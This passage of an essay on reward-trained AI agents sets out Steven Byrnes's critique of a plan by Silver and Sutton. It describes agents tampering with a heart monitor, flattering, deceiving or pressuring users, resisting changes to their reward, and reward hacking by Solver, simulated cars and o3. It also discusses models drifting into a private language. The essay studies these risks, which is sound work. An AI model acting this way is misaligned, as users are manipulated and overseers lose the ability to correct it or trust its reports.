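Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that their plan leaves this problem unsolved. An agent trained this way learns to do whatever earns the reward, which isn't the same as caring about the user. A fitness agent might find it easier to interfere with the heart monitor than to get someone to exercise. Even if the user's satisfaction were the final test, a capable agent could flatter, deceive or pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. It would also have reason to prevent people from changing a reward it was already good at earning. In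 Byrnes's view, people have innate drives that make them care about others, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would do the same for an AI. Language models pick up some human habits by imitating people, but an agent that learned only from rewards wouldn't.

Plenty of evidence shows that learners exploit badly chosen rewards. Kuba and colleagues' Solver answered in Python because its reward model gave such answers high scores, and some simulated cars in Tartu avoided a red-light penalty by driving into the oncoming lane. Those researchers noticed the problem and could change the reward, as Silver and Sutton would expect. Byrnes worries about systems capable enough to hide the problem or resist the change, and these small cases can't show whether he is right.

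Pretraining on human text doesn't guarantee good behavior either. OpenAI's o3 was pretrained on a great deal of it, but still increasingly favored what its grader would reward as RL went on. Similarly, a reward based on people's visible concern could teach an agent to avoid causing alarm, whether or not it causes harm. Human text therefore seems to provide useful habits that strong RL can weaken, so developers who keep it still need a good reward.

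The two sides also disagree about how much people should give up for more capable systems. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. *the data bottleneck that threatens to strangle scaling*, a post on LessWrong, compares a model that learns from its own output to an isolated group that gradually develops its own dialect. Its author expects small differences from human language to grow as the model's own text outweighs the original.

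A private language might be acceptable in a system that designs materials, since anyone can test the material. It is a bigger problem for an assistant that has to explain itself or fit in with human customs. Which side of the road people drive on depends on the particular world, as the capital of France does, so a system can learn it only from people.
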